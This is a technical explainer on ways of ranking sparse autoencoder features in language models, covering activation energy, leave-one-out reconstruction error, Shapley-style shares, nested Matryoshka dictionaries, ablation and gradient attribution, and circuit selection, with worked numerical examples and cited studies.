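Leaving out the background didn't improve removal, although the methods also differ in how they choose the number of features, and Baker used only one random seed. The suppression strength mattered more than which of the two scores selected the features. ESSI's advantage is that it needs about 9,000 times less computation than SAeUron's full search when the strength is set automatically. When the strength is found by search, ESSI needs only about eight times less, because most of the computation then goes into generating test images.

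### Energy as a weight

Scores can also determine how much each feature counts in a comparison of whole dictionaries. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare autoencoders that differ only in their random seed, and weight each feature by its share of the total energy:

weight of feature i = (energy of i) / (sum of the energies of all features)

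The weights add up to one, although the energies themselves don't add up to the energy of the reconstruction when contributions overlap. Suvorikova and colleagues then look for a cheap way to move the weight in one dictionary onto the features of the other. Moving one unit of weight from feature j to feature k costs

c_jk = 2 (1 − ρ_jk), where ρ_jk = mean(f_j f_k) / √(mean(f_j²) × mean(f_k²))

The cost is 0 if the two features' activations are always proportional, and 2 if the features never fire on the same token. A feature's weight can go to several partners, which is useful when one dictionary has a single feature for something that the other splits into several. The total cost measures how different the dictionaries are, and it is exactly the sum of the contributions from each feature.

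In the larger models they tested, energy was concentrated in a few features. They ranked the features of each dictionary by energy on 256 ordinary documents and divided them into groups with about 50%, 40% and 10% of the total. In dictionaries of 3,072 and 6,144 features, the top group had 2 to 3 features for TinyStories-33M, 6 to 11 for GPT-2 Small and 12 to 16 for Pythia-160M. These features fired in at least three quarters of the documents, often on punctuation and function words such as "the". A list of the top features by energy would therefore consist largely of features like these.

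Low-energy features accounted for much of the difference between dictionaries. Averaged over five autoencoders for each model and size, the lowest-energy features, which together held 10% of the energy, accounted for 28–40% of the difference, while the highest-energy features, which held 50%, accounted for only 16–29%. For the smallest model, with dictionaries of 64 features, the low-energy group's share of the difference was only 1.3 to 1.4 times its share of the energy.

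Suvorikova and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these shares. They also grouped the features using ordinary documents but measured the effect on documents about animals and families, where some of the low-energy features may have had more energy. Even so, the result is a reason not to drop low-energy features before comparing dictionaries, since doing so would remove much of the disagreement.

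### Every score belongs to a dataset

All of these scores are averages over a dataset, so they depend on both the autoencoder and the dataset. For any fixed p, the score on a mixture of texts is the weighted average of the scores on its parts. If a feature has an energy of 0.64 on legal text and never fires on anything else, its energy is 0.064 in a corpus that is 10% legal text and 0.0064 in one that is 1% legal text. The same feature could therefore rank near the top in one corpus and far down in the other.

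Suvorikova and colleagues measured how much this affects their comparison. They trained five autoencoders on TinyStories-1M, a very small language model trained on children's stories, and compared them on 768 stories about animals and 768 about families. The average cost was 1.028 on the animal stories and 1.054 on the family stories, although the dictionaries were identical. They combined the weights from one topic with the costs from the other and found that changes in the energy weights explained 64% of the difference. The rest came from changes in which features fired together. When they gave every feature the same weight, they could no longer detect a difference between the topics.

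Some of the shift in energy comes from animal and family words. One feature responds mainly to "mom", "my" and "dad", and 81% of its energy falls on family words. But animal and family words make up only 3.4% of the tokens, and excluding them left 78% of the difference between topics, so most of the shift came from other words in the stories.

The difference in total cost was indistinguishable from zero in the larger models once Suvorikova and colleagues used ten seeds. However, a small total difference can result from larger changes that offset each other. In their five-seed comparison for GPT-2 Small with 3,072 features, the change in weights lowered the cost on family stories by 0.0029, and the change in which features fired together raised it by 0.0027.

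Feature rankings from two datasets can agree at the very top but differ further down. Swift and Psounis applied their score to two datasets of instructions and conversations, using the same autoencoder with 65,536 features. The top ten features were the same and in the same order. The two lists shared 66% of their top 50 features, 45% of their top 100 and only 26.5% of their top 200. The overlap then rose to 64% of the top 1,000. Researchers who examine only the top ten features might reach the same conclusions from either dataset, but most of the top 200 would be different features.

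Even within one dataset, researchers have to choose which time steps to average over. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* ranks features by mean activation twice, once over every time step of a robot's task and once over only short windows around recurring events. A feature that is active only around the events can rank first in the second ranking but below a feature that is moderately active throughout the task in the first.

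A sample can also miss the texts that matter most. In a simulation by Suvorikova and colleagues, one document in 200 was of a type that had a large effect on the energies. Of 200 samples with 64 documents each, 145 contained no such document, and none of the confidence intervals from those 145 contained the true value. With 4,096 documents per sample, the intervals contained it 93.5% of the time, close to the intended 95%. Resampling the documents can't reveal this problem, because a type of text missing from the sample is missing from every resample.

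## Contribution to the reconstruction

Autoencoders are trained to keep squared error small, so a natural way to score a feature is to remove it and measure how much the error rises. Unlike frequency and energy, which describe a feature on its own, this score also depends on what the other features add on the same token, so it can show that a strongly active feature is making the reconstruction worse. It also takes little compute, because it needs only the activation vector, its reconstruction and the decoder directions, with no second run of the language model.

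### The leave-one-out error

Let r = x − x̂ be the residual, the part of the activation vector that the reconstruction misses. If we set f_i(x) to zero and leave every other activation alone, the reconstruction loses f_i d_i and the residual becomes r + f_i d_i. For a decoder direction of length one, the new squared error is

‖r + f_i d_i‖² = ‖r‖² + 2 f_i (r · d_i) + f_i²

Subtracting the old error, ‖r‖², leaves the leave-one-out error:

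Δ_i = f_i² + 2 f_i (r · d_i)

The average of f_i² over the dataset is the feature's energy, so the other term is a correction for the residual. The correction is zero when r is orthogonal to d_i. If r points partly along d_i, the activation was too small, and removing the feature increases the squared error by more than f_i². If r points partly the other way, the activation was too large. For an activation of 3, Δ_i is 12 when r · d_i is 0.5, 9 when it is 0, and −3 when it is −2, where removing the feature improves the reconstruction. With the other features fixed, the best activation would be f_i + r · d_i, and a feature increases the error when its activation is more than twice that value.

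For some ideal encoders, Δ_i depends only on the activation. Suppose an encoder finds the best possible activations for a given dictionary under an L1 penalty of weight λ. No small change to an active f_i can then lower the loss. The squared error changes at a rate of −2 (r · d_i) as f_i grows, and the penalty at a rate of λ, so the two must cancel:

−2 (r · d_i) + λ = 0, so r · d_i = λ/2

Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, gives the same condition for regression with an L1 penalty, except that the inner product is λ because the squared error there carries a factor of one half. Substituting λ/2 into the leave-one-out error gives

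Δ_i = f_i² + λ f_i

The extra λ f_i arises because the penalty keeps each activation below the value that would reconstruct best, which is the shrinkage mentioned earlier. Averaged over a dataset, the score is the energy plus λ times the mean activation, and this added term can change how features rank. In the earlier example with three features, B had slightly more energy than C (0.64 against 0.625) but a lower mean activation (0.08 against 0.25). If those activations were optimal under an L1 penalty, C would rank above B once λ exceeded about 0.09.

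In this case too, the feature's energy, f_i², equals the increase in training loss from removing the feature. The squared error rises by f_i² + λ f_i, but the penalty falls by λ f_i.

TopK autoencoders have no such penalty. If the activations minimize the squared reconstruction error for the set of features that fire, r · d_i is zero for each of those features and Δ_i is f_i².

A trained encoder only approximates these optima. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that one linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity can't recover every sparse code when there are more features than dimensions and at least two can be active at once. This holds even where a slower method could recover the codes exactly. The encoder's values before the nonlinearity span no more dimensions than x has, which is too few to produce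 the correct code for every combination of active features.

The shortfall can be large. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), replacing a trained encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, while keeping the dictionary frozen, raised the share of the language model's loss recovered by 0.073 on Qwen2.5-3B and by 0.118 on Llama-3.2-1B. Orthogonal matching pursuit adds features one at a time and refits all the active ones after each addition. These dictionaries had 293 times fewer learned values than an ordinary one, and the gap was smaller in less compressed dictionaries.

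For a real autoencoder, it is therefore safer to compute r · d_i, which takes one inner product per active feature, than to assume its value. Recomputing the activations with a better method would also bring the scores closer to the ideal formulas, but wouldn't necessarily make the features more meaningful. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reviews experiments in which refining the activations of a fixed dictionary improved the reconstruction but barely changed how well BatchTopK features detected known concepts.

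### Averaging over tokens or over firings

We can average Δ_i over a dataset in two ways. The average over all tokens measures how much the reconstruction of the dataset depends on the feature. Dividing it by the variance of the activation vectors gives the rise in FVU when the feature is removed. The average over only the tokens where the feature fires measures how much the feature matters when it is present. As with energy, the average over all tokens equals the average over firing tokens times the firing frequency.

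Scoring features per firing and scoring them over all tokens can produce opposite rankings. Suppose one feature fires with an activation of 20 on one token in 100,000, another fires with an activation of 1 on one token in ten, and the residual is orthogonal to both. The rare feature scores 400 per firing and the common one scores 1, but averaged over all tokens, the rare feature scores 0.004 and the common one 0.1. We would drop the rare feature first if we wanted to shrink the dictionary with little loss of accuracy, but we would look at it first if we wanted to understand the few texts on which it fires.

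*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* uses the per-firing average as one of six statistics for predicting whether a feature reappears after retraining. Because an average over a few firings is unreliable, the study requires at least 100 firings per feature in its 1.31 million tokens. This excludes features that fire less than about once every 13,000 tokens, including the rare feature in the example above. In Pythia-70M autoencoders with 64 active features per token, 97% of features met the requirement. With 256 active features per token, only 21% did, mostly because 69% of the dictionary never fired.

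Like energy, this score is sensitive to the length of the activation vectors. In the same study, its spread across features was 142 times as large for GPT-2 Small as for Pythia-70M. The first token of each text probably accounts for some of the difference, since its activation vector is 34 times the median length in GPT-2 Small and 9 times the median in Pythia-70M. If one token's vector in a text of 128 tokens is 34 times as long as each of the others, its squared length is about nine times the sum of the other 127 squared lengths. A feature that only helps to reconstruct first tokens could then top the ranking under either average, so it is useful to compute the scores with and without that position.

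### Why the scores don't add up

As mentioned earlier, energies don't add up when contributions overlap, and the same goes for leave-one-out errors. Suvorikova and colleagues give the exact relation for energy. With directions of length one, the energy of the summed contributions is

mean of ‖Σ f_j d_j‖² = (sum of the energies) + 2 Σ mean(f_j f_k) (d_j · d_k)

where the last sum runs over all pairs of different features. A pair adds nothing if the two features never fire on the same token or if their directions are orthogonal. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) assumes orthogonality of this kind, between the subspaces that belong to different features of the model, in order to split the training loss into one term per feature. A dictionary with more directions than dimensions can't satisfy it for every pair.

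Small overlaps can matter because there are so many pairs. Suppose 50 features fire on a token, each with an activation of 1. Their squared activations sum to 50, and they form 1,225 pairs. If every pair has a cosine of 0.02, the cross terms add another 49 and nearly double the total. If each cosine is instead 0.02 or -0.02 at random, the cross terms mostly cancel, and their sum typically has a magnitude of about 1.4.

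Strong overlaps can make single scores badly misleading. Suppose two features both have an activation of 5, and the cosine between their directions is −0.9. We can choose axes so that their contributions are about (1.12, 4.87) and (1.12, −4.87), which sum to (2.24, 0). If this sum is exactly the vector to reconstruct and the bias is zero, the squared errors are as follows.

| Features kept | Squared error |
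|---|---|
| Both | 0 |
| Only one | 25 |
| Neither | 5 |

Each feature has an energy of 25 and a leave-one-out error of 25, but together they have an energy of 25 + 25 − 45 = 5. Removing one feature adds 25 to the error, while removing both adds only 5, so removing the second after the first lowers the error by 20. This can also happen in real dictionaries. Delisle and Tan find that in some of them, features jointly reconstruct the direction of greatest variance while their other components cancel.

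The error of 25 is large because the remaining feature keeps its old activation. If we remove one feature and refit the other, the other's activation drops from 5 to 0.5 and the error falls to 4.75. So most of the original error comes from a component that the removed feature used to cancel, not from information that only the removed feature carried. Refitting this way shows how hard a feature is to replace, but it requires solving a small least-squares problem for every active feature on every token.

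With a cosine of +0.9, single scores err in the other direction. Removing either feature still costs 25, but removing both costs 95.

### Dividing the total exactly

One way to get scores that do add up is to take the inner product of each contribution with the whole reconstruction. Write s for the sum of all the contributions, which is the reconstruction without the bias. Then

share of feature i = f_i d_i · s

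These shares sum over all features to s · s = ‖s‖², the full energy on that token. In the cancelling pair, each feature's share is 25 − 22.5 = 2.5, so the two sum to 5.

This is also the Shapley value of the energy. The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. It adds them one at a time, records how much the total rises as each one joins, and averages over every possible order. When feature i joins a set J of features, the energy rises by

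f_i² + 2 Σ f_i f_j (d_i · d_j), summed over the features j in J

In a random order, any other feature j comes before i half the time. Averaging therefore halves each cross term, leaving f_i² + Σ_{j≠i} f_i f_j (d_i · d_j), which equals f_i d_i · s. Colini-Baldeschi, Scarsini and Vaccari (2016), in *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value*, prove the corresponding result for the variance of an investment portfolio, where each asset's share is its covariance with the total return. The same steps work with inner products in place of covariances.

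Shapley values usually take a lot of computation, because n contributors can be ordered in n! ways. The formula here needs only one inner product with s for each active feature.

The share measures a feature's part in the reconstruction, whether or not the reconstruction is accurate. The same averaging can instead divide up the reduction in squared error, which gives feature i the amount f_i d_i · s + 2 f_i (r · d_i). The second term is the correction that appeared in the leave-one-out error. It is zero when the reconstruction is perfect, and the two versions then agree.

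Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues point out another useful property of shares. If several contributors are merged into one, its share is exactly the sum of theirs. So if one dictionary has a single feature for punctuation and another divides the same contribution among separate features for commas, periods and question marks, the group's total share is the same in both. Standard deviations don't have this property, so it is important to divide up the squared length rather than the length.

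The disadvantage is that a share doesn't predict how much the error changes when we remove one feature. In the cancelling pair, removing a feature with a share of 2.5 raises the error by 25. Shares can also be negative. If two features point in exactly opposite directions with activations of 1 and 2, their shares are −1 and 2, but under perfect reconstruction removing the weaker one raises the error by 1. If all the contributions cancel completely, every feature gets a share of zero, however strongly it fires.

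Matching pursuit, a simpler relative of the method in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, also divides the reduction in squared error exactly among features. At each step it picks the direction with the largest inner product with the residual and subtracts that direction's contribution. A step with coefficient c lowers the squared error by exactly c², so these reductions sum to the total. But features picked earlier get all the credit for what they share with later ones, whereas the Shapley value averages over all orders.

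Researchers can train autoencoders to encode this way, but the results so far are discouraging. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that, on artificial data, such autoencoders improved their reconstruction by exploiting the overlap between directions and did not learn the true features. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a feature corresponds to something real in the model.

### Removing features in groups

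Removing several features at once directly accounts for interactions between them. If the contributions of a group G sum to g, removing the group raises the error by ‖g‖² + 2 (r · g), which includes any cancellation within the group.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) used group removal to compare stable features, which reappear in nearly every retraining, with unstable ones, which almost never do, in TopK autoencoders for GPT-2. Stable features fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one, which gave the unstable group about 1.6 times as many firings. Removing the unstable group still reduced explained variance much less than removing the stable group.

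Removing a group of features measures their combined effect but doesn't show how much each one contributed. Testing every group is infeasible, since a dictionary of 16,384 features has 134 million pairs alone. Testing only random groups requires fewer tests, but features whose contributions cancel rarely end up in the same group. If a random group of 100 features from this dictionary contains one member of a cancelling pair, the chance that it contains the other is 0.6%. Grouping features by how much their contributions overlap would keep such pairs together, but the scores would then depend on where we draw the group boundaries.

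### Nested dictionaries

Instead of correcting the scores afterwards, we can train the dictionary so that its features come in order of importance. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, do this by asking the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation vector without the rest. Their loss adds up the squared errors of several reconstructions:

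L(x) = Σ ‖x − x̂_m‖², summed over the chosen sizes m

where x̂_m uses only the first m features. (There is also a small extra term.) For Gemma-2-2B, the sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 features take part in all five reconstructions, while the last 34,816 take part in only one. This pushes broadly useful features to the front, and in a similar autoencoder the early features did fire more often.

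A feature's position therefore gives a rough ranking with five levels, one per block. Features within a block are unordered, and more than half the dictionary is in the last block. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that features within a block can still be redundant. Using more blocks makes the ranking finer, but when Bussmann and colleagues went from five blocks to ten, the autoencoder recovered noticeably less of the language model's loss.

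Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, go further and treat every feature as its own block. With a small set of orthogonal directions, an earlier version of this training method recovers the principal components, ordered by the variance they explain. For larger dictionaries, Wang and colleagues state a theorem that the features come out in order of firing frequency. That can't hold in general, because the loss is a squared error, and putting the higher-energy of two orthogonal features first leaves a smaller error even if it fires less often. In their artificial data, every feature has the same distribution of strengths, so frequency and energy give essentially the same order. The learned order had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the true order in that data, against 0.12 for a Matryoshka autoencoder with fixed blocks. On Gemma-2-2B,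 strict ordering made the reconstruction slightly worse.

Nested training can't rank the features of an existing dictionary, since it produces a new one. Training with five nested sizes took about 50% longer than ordinary training. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka autoencoder explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, but its decoder directions overlapped less, which should make the cross terms between features smaller. General features also kept more of their own contribution. In an ordinary autoencoder for a model trained on children's stories, a feature for female words stopped firing on "Lily" because a more specific feature fired on that name instead, but in the Matryoshka version the general feature still fired on it.

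The lost variance may have little effect on the language model's performance. At higher L0, replacing activation vectors with Matryoshka reconstructions gave about the same cross-entropy loss as using BatchTopK reconstructions, even though the Matryoshka reconstructions had a larger squared error.

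## Effect on the model's output

A feature can make up a large part of the activation vector without affecting the model's predictions, because the later layers may not use its direction. Suppose an activation vector has two entries and the later layers use only the second. A feature that contributes (10, 0) has 100 times the energy of one that contributes (0, 1), and removing it damages the reconstruction far more, but only the smaller feature can change the model's predictions. Similarly, 40% of the dense features at one layer of Gemma 2 2B lie in directions with little direct effect on the predicted token.

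We can only measure a feature's effect on the model's output with a score that involves the later layers, so we have to change the feature's activation and see how the output changes.

### Removing a feature while the model runs

An ablation of one feature on one token takes six steps:

1. Run the model on a text. Save the activation vector x at the chosen layer and token, along with the model's predictions.
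2. Encode x to get the feature activations, decode them to get the reconstruction x̂, and save the error e = x − x̂.
3. Set f_i to zero and leave the other activations as they are.
4. Decode again and add e back.
5. Run the remaining layers on the result.
6. Compare the new predictions with the saved ones.

Step 4 produces the vector x̂ − f_i d_i + e, which equals x − f_i d_i. The whole procedure therefore amounts to subtracting the feature's contribution from x. If L(x) is the model's loss as a function of the activation vector, then

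ablation effect of feature i = L(x − f_i d_i) − L(x)

A positive value means that the feature was helping the model to predict the text.

Without the error term e, the result would mix the feature's effect with the autoencoder's reconstruction error, which can be large. The public autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B used in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) left 6% of the variance unexplained at the first layer and 53% at layer 22. Adding e back makes the unmodified model the baseline. However, e may carry some of the same information as the feature, and ablating the feature does not remove that information from e.

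Researchers can measure the change in output as a change in cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that came next. They can also use KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which registers any change in the predictions, whether it makes them better or worse. For a task with a known answer, they often use the difference between two logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. For example, they might subtract the logit of "is" from the logit of "are" after a plural subject.

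### What to put in the feature's place

Zero is only one possible replacement value, and each choice answers a different question.

- Replacement by zero shows what the model would predict if the feature were off. This is a natural comparison for most features, because they are off on nearly every token anyway.
- Replacement by the feature's mean activation shows how much depends on its being more or less active than usual.
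- Replacement by a resampled value, taken from a different input, shows how much depends on the difference between the two inputs.

For a rare feature, replacing the activation with zero is almost the same as replacing it with the mean. If the feature fires at 8 on 1% of tokens, its mean is 0.08. But if a dense feature varies between 7 and 9 on every token, with a mean of 8, replacing it with zero changes the activation by about 8, while replacing it with the mean changes it by at most 1. Using zero could then make the model's output much worse just because the later layers never receive such a vector in normal use.

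Resampling usually uses a pair of inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Features that are equally active on both get a score of zero, even if the model couldn't predict a verb without them. This narrows the search. In Li and Subramani's experiments, only 10,700 to 31,100 of the 425,984 features across all layers differed between paired inputs.

Li and Subramani also compared replacement by zero and by the mean, though not for autoencoder features. The drops in accuracy under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 when they ablated sets of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and 0.80 to 0.86 when they ablated sets of neurons.

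### Attribution: estimating every effect at once

Even if we skip the features that are already at zero, ablating the rest one at a time takes 50,000 runs for a text of 1,000 tokens with 50 active features per token. Attribution replaces these runs with an estimate from calculus. For a small change v to the activation vector,

L(x + v) ≈ L(x) + v · g

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to x. Ablation makes the change v = −f_i d_i, so its estimated effect is

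attribution of feature i = −f_i (d_i · g)

The activation f_i is the feature's strength, and −(d_i · g) is the model's sensitivity, or how fast the loss would rise if we slightly reduced the activation. A feature with activation 10 and sensitivity 0.001 scores 0.01, while one with activation 0.5 and sensitivity 0.2 scores 0.1. If we replace the activation with a value r instead of zero, the estimated change in loss is (r − f_i)(d_i · g).

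The gradient g is the same for every feature on a token, so one forward pass and one backward pass through the model give g for all the tokens in a text. Each active feature then requires only one inner product.

The same formula works for other measures of the output, but not for the KL divergence from the original predictions. That divergence is at its minimum of zero before the ablation, so its gradient is zero and every feature would get an attribution of zero.

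Anthropic's interpretability team tried attribution on the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", using an autoencoder at layer 9 of an 18-layer model. They scored the features active on "Jordan" by their effect on the logit of "basketball" minus the logit of "golf". One feature scored clearly highest, and the texts that activated it most contained words such as "layup" and "point guard". The same method found a baseball feature for Babe Ruth and a tennis feature for Serena Williams.

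Some features that respond to the ends of names also scored high for Jordan and Ruth but not for Williams. The researchers guessed that the model needs the full names of Jordan and Ruth but only "Serena" for Williams. To test this, they changed several athletes' surnames to Smith. The model's answers got worse in exactly the cases where one of these features had scored high, confirming that attribution had identified part of the mechanism.

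### Where the linear estimate fails

Attribution assumes that the loss keeps changing at the same rate as the feature is removed. This assumption is badly wrong when the model is already confident. Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens, and the correct one leads by 6 logits, all due to one feature with an activation of 6. The loss is ln(1 + e⁻⁶), or about 0.002. Without the feature, the two tokens would tie and the loss would be ln 2, or 0.693, so the ablation effect is about 0.69. But the slope of the loss at a lead of 6 is only −0.0025, so the attribution is 6 × 0.0025 = 0.015, nearly 50 times too small.

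Integrated gradients fix this by averaging the gradient over several points between the replacement value and the original activation:

integrated attribution of feature i = −f_i × (average of d_i · g over N points between 0 and f_i)

In the example, ten evenly spaced points from 0 to 5.4 give an estimate of 0.85. The estimate approaches the exact value of 0.69 as the number of points increases, because adding up a function's slope along a path gives its total change.

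*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al.) compared both estimates with real ablations. Plain attribution was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the earliest layers. Integrated gradients with ten points were much more accurate in those layers, so the paper used them for its main results.

For the features of one layer, integrated gradients with N steps need about N times as much computation as plain attribution, but only if all the features move along the path together. The scores then add up to the effect of replacing all the features, but one feature's score is no longer exactly the effect of removing it alone. Features in different layers need separate calculations because later features depend on earlier ones, so the computation for a whole model grows with its depth.

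Even exact ablation of single features misses interactions. If two features carry the same information and the model needs only one of them, removing either changes nothing, but removing both would make the output worse. Later layers can also compensate for a removed component, an effect called self-repair. In a study of attention heads described by Anthropic's team, the normalization step caused about 30% of the self-repair on the tokens where the heads had the largest direct effects. When several parts of the model push the output toward the same token, removing one of them shortens the activation vector, and normalization then scales up the rest. A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a feature.

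Testing every combination of features is as infeasible here as it is for reconstruction error, so *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya et al., 2026) uses gradient descent to learn scores that rank the features. Each training step picks a random number k, leaves roughly the k highest-scoring features unchanged, and replaces the others with their values from a contrasting input. It then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original behavior. Because many features are replaced at once, the scores can account for interactions between them.

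The method was tested on several kinds of units in Llama-3.1-8B, including autoencoder features. For all of them, its rankings preserved more of the model's behaviour, averaged over circuit sizes, than those from integrated gradients. On a measure that gives more weight to small circuits, it scored either higher than integrated gradients or slightly lower, depending on the unit. However, the method requires 5,000 training steps for each task.

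### From single tokens to a dataset

Ablation and attribution both produce a number for each token, which researchers then have to combine over a dataset. Consider three features and their effects on the loss over 1,000 tokens:

- P has an effect of +0.5 on 100 tokens and −0.5 on another 100.
- Q has an effect of +0.02 on every token.
- R has an effect of +8 on five tokens.

| Feature | Signed mean | Absolute mean | 99th percentile of absolute values |
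|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Q | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| R | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |

R ranks first by signed mean, and P ranks first by absolute mean and by high percentile. The signed mean measures whether the feature makes the model's predictions better or worse overall, so if a feature helps on some tokens and hurts on others, those effects cancel out. The absolute mean measures how much the feature affects the predictions in either direction. Both means can depend on a few extreme tokens, as they do for R. A high percentile is less sensitive to such tokens, but it ignores any effect that occurs on too few tokens.

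Averaging signed attributions to the cross-entropy loss on ordinary text can also hide a useful feature's effect. Suppose that whenever a feature fires, token A comes next 80% of the time and token B comes next otherwise. The feature correctly raises the model's probability for A from 50% to 80%, which puts A's logit 1.39 above B's. The attribution is 1.39 × 0.2 = 0.28 when A comes next and −1.39 × 0.8 = −1.11 when B does, so the average is exactly zero. Yet removing the feature would raise the average loss from 0.50 to 0.69.

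Signed mean attributions to the loss tend to be close to zero for a well-calibrated model, one whose probabilities match how often each token really follows, even for features that matter. This is because, on average, no small change to the activation vector can improve or worsen such a model's loss. Averaging absolute values avoids the problem, and so does replacing the loss with a metric that has a fixed right answer, such as the logit of "basketball" minus that of "golf".

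### Distilling a core of 197 features

In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling use attribution to decide which features to carry over into a new dictionary. They used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of about 65,000 features. To score a feature on a token, they take the inner product of its unit-length decoder direction with the gradient of the loss, multiply it by the feature's activation, and take the absolute value. The feature's overall score is the 99th percentile of these values across tokens. They chose a high percentile because the values are heavy-tailed and they wanted features with large attributions repeatedly, not just once.

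The method sorts the features by score and keeps the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total score. Only features in the smallest of the nested reconstructions are candidates, so most of the dictionary is excluded.

The selected features become the core of the next autoencoder. Martin-Linares and Ling copy and freeze these features' encoder vectors, but all the decoder directions, encoder offsets and other features start again from random values. The core takes part in every nested reconstruction and can fire freely, while the remaining features compete for a limited number of places. After training, they score the features again and select a new core. They run seven of these cycles, using 500 million tokens of text. The final core consists of the 197 features they select after both the sixth and seventh cycles.

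Few features survived from one cycle to the next when 20 to 80 features outside the core could be active per token. Many survived at 160 or 320, but training broke down at 640. The main experiment used 320.

Using the 99th percentile excludes any feature that fires on less than 1% of tokens, because its 99th percentile is zero however large its effect is when it fires. With 320 active features per token in a dictionary of this size, the average feature fires on only about 0.5% of tokens, so the core can contain only features that are more common than average.

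To check that the core was useful, Martin-Linares and Ling trained another autoencoder with 197 random encoder vectors in its place. This autoencoder almost stopped using its core during training, while the one with the distilled core kept using its own. They conclude that selection by attribution is essential, but random vectors are a weak comparison because almost any trained feature should be more useful than a random direction. A core of the most frequent or highest-energy features would have better tested whether attribution made the difference.

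They then used the distilled core to train new autoencoders at six sparsity levels and evaluated them on SAEBench, a standard set of tests. The new autoencoders matched or beat ordinary Matryoshka autoencoders on several tests. The gains were clearest on two of them:

- The absorption test checks whether general features stop firing where more specific ones take over, as the feature for female words did on "Lily".
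- RAVEL checks whether researchers can change one fact that the model associates with something, such as a city's country, without changing others.

Automated interpretability scores fell sharply when few features were active per token. The main comparison also gave the new autoencoders an advantage, because their core features fired in addition to the usual number of active features. The overall trends were similar when the core features had to compete with the other features for a place within that number.

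### Selecting circuits by effect

Marks and colleagues use causal scores to find the features behind a particular behavior. They treat the features at many sites in the model and the autoencoders' errors as nodes in a network. They keep a node if the absolute value of its average effect on a metric is above a threshold, and select the connections between nodes in the same way. They average the effects at each position separately if all the sentences follow one template. Otherwise, they add up a feature's effects over all positions in a text before averaging across texts.

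"Sparse Feature Circuits" tests circuits of autoencoder features on subject-verb agreement, using pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. Everything outside the circuit is replaced with its mean value, and the circuit is scored by how much of the model's performance remains. About 100 nodes were enough to recover most of the performance of Pythia-70M, and about 500 for Gemma-2-2B. When the circuits were built from neurons instead of features, recovering half the performance took about 1,500 neurons for Pythia-70M and about 50,000 for Gemma-2-2B.

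The comparison favours features, because each error node counts as one node but can hold as much information as a whole activation vector. When the researchers removed the error nodes in the residual stream, performance dropped severely. They also left the first third of each circuit out of the evaluation, because early features respond to particular words and the test sentences used different words.

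Li and Subramani also tested whether circuits are consistent, meaning that the same features matter on different examples of a task, and specific, meaning that removing a task's circuit harms that task more than others. They used Gemma-2-2B on six tasks, with one autoencoder of about 16,000 features at each layer. For each example, they selected the top 10% of scored features. A task's circuit consisted of the features selected in at least half of its examples.

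| Unit | Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | Extra loss of accuracy from removing a task's own circuit rather than another's |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 91–100% | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| Autoencoder features | 17.3% | 28.3% |

The last column is a percentage of the model's normal accuracy. Feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent, and most of that advantage came from one task, two-digit addition. But they were about a tenth of the size, averaging 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons. On the three tasks where features were most consistent, autoencoders with about 65,000 features per layer did no better.

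The low consistency makes averages over examples risky. In one task, the model has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Removing the 256 features in the task's circuit left accuracy at 100%. But when the researchers removed each example's own top 10% of features, the probability of the correct name fell by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. Some of the larger effect may come from removing more features, since an example's top 10% is over 1,000 features.

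### How an effect spreads over the vocabulary

An early measure from Gao and colleagues describes how many predictions a feature affects. They removed one feature at a time on a token and recorded the change in every logit, for that token and the following ones, 16 positions in all. At each position they subtracted the median change, because raising all the logits equally doesn't alter the probabilities. If v is the resulting list of changes, their measure is

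(sum of |v_j|)² / (sum of v_j²)

divided by the length of the list. If n of the changes are equal in size and the rest are zero, the measure is n divided by the length.

At layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, features scored 10–14%. Single entries of the activation vector scored 60% when removed, close to the 64% expected for random changes. The effects of features are therefore fairly concentrated, although 10% of GPT-2's vocabulary is about 5,000 tokens. The score doesn't depend on the size of the effect (doubling every change leaves it the same), so it can't rank features by importance.

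### Reading a feature's role from the weights

We can also roughly estimate a feature's effect without running the model. At the last layer, each token's logit is the inner product of the normalized activation vector with a fixed vector for that token. The inner product of a feature's decoder direction with the token's vector therefore roughly measures how much the feature raises that logit per unit of activation. It corresponds to the sensitivity factor in attribution, but covers only the direct path to the output.

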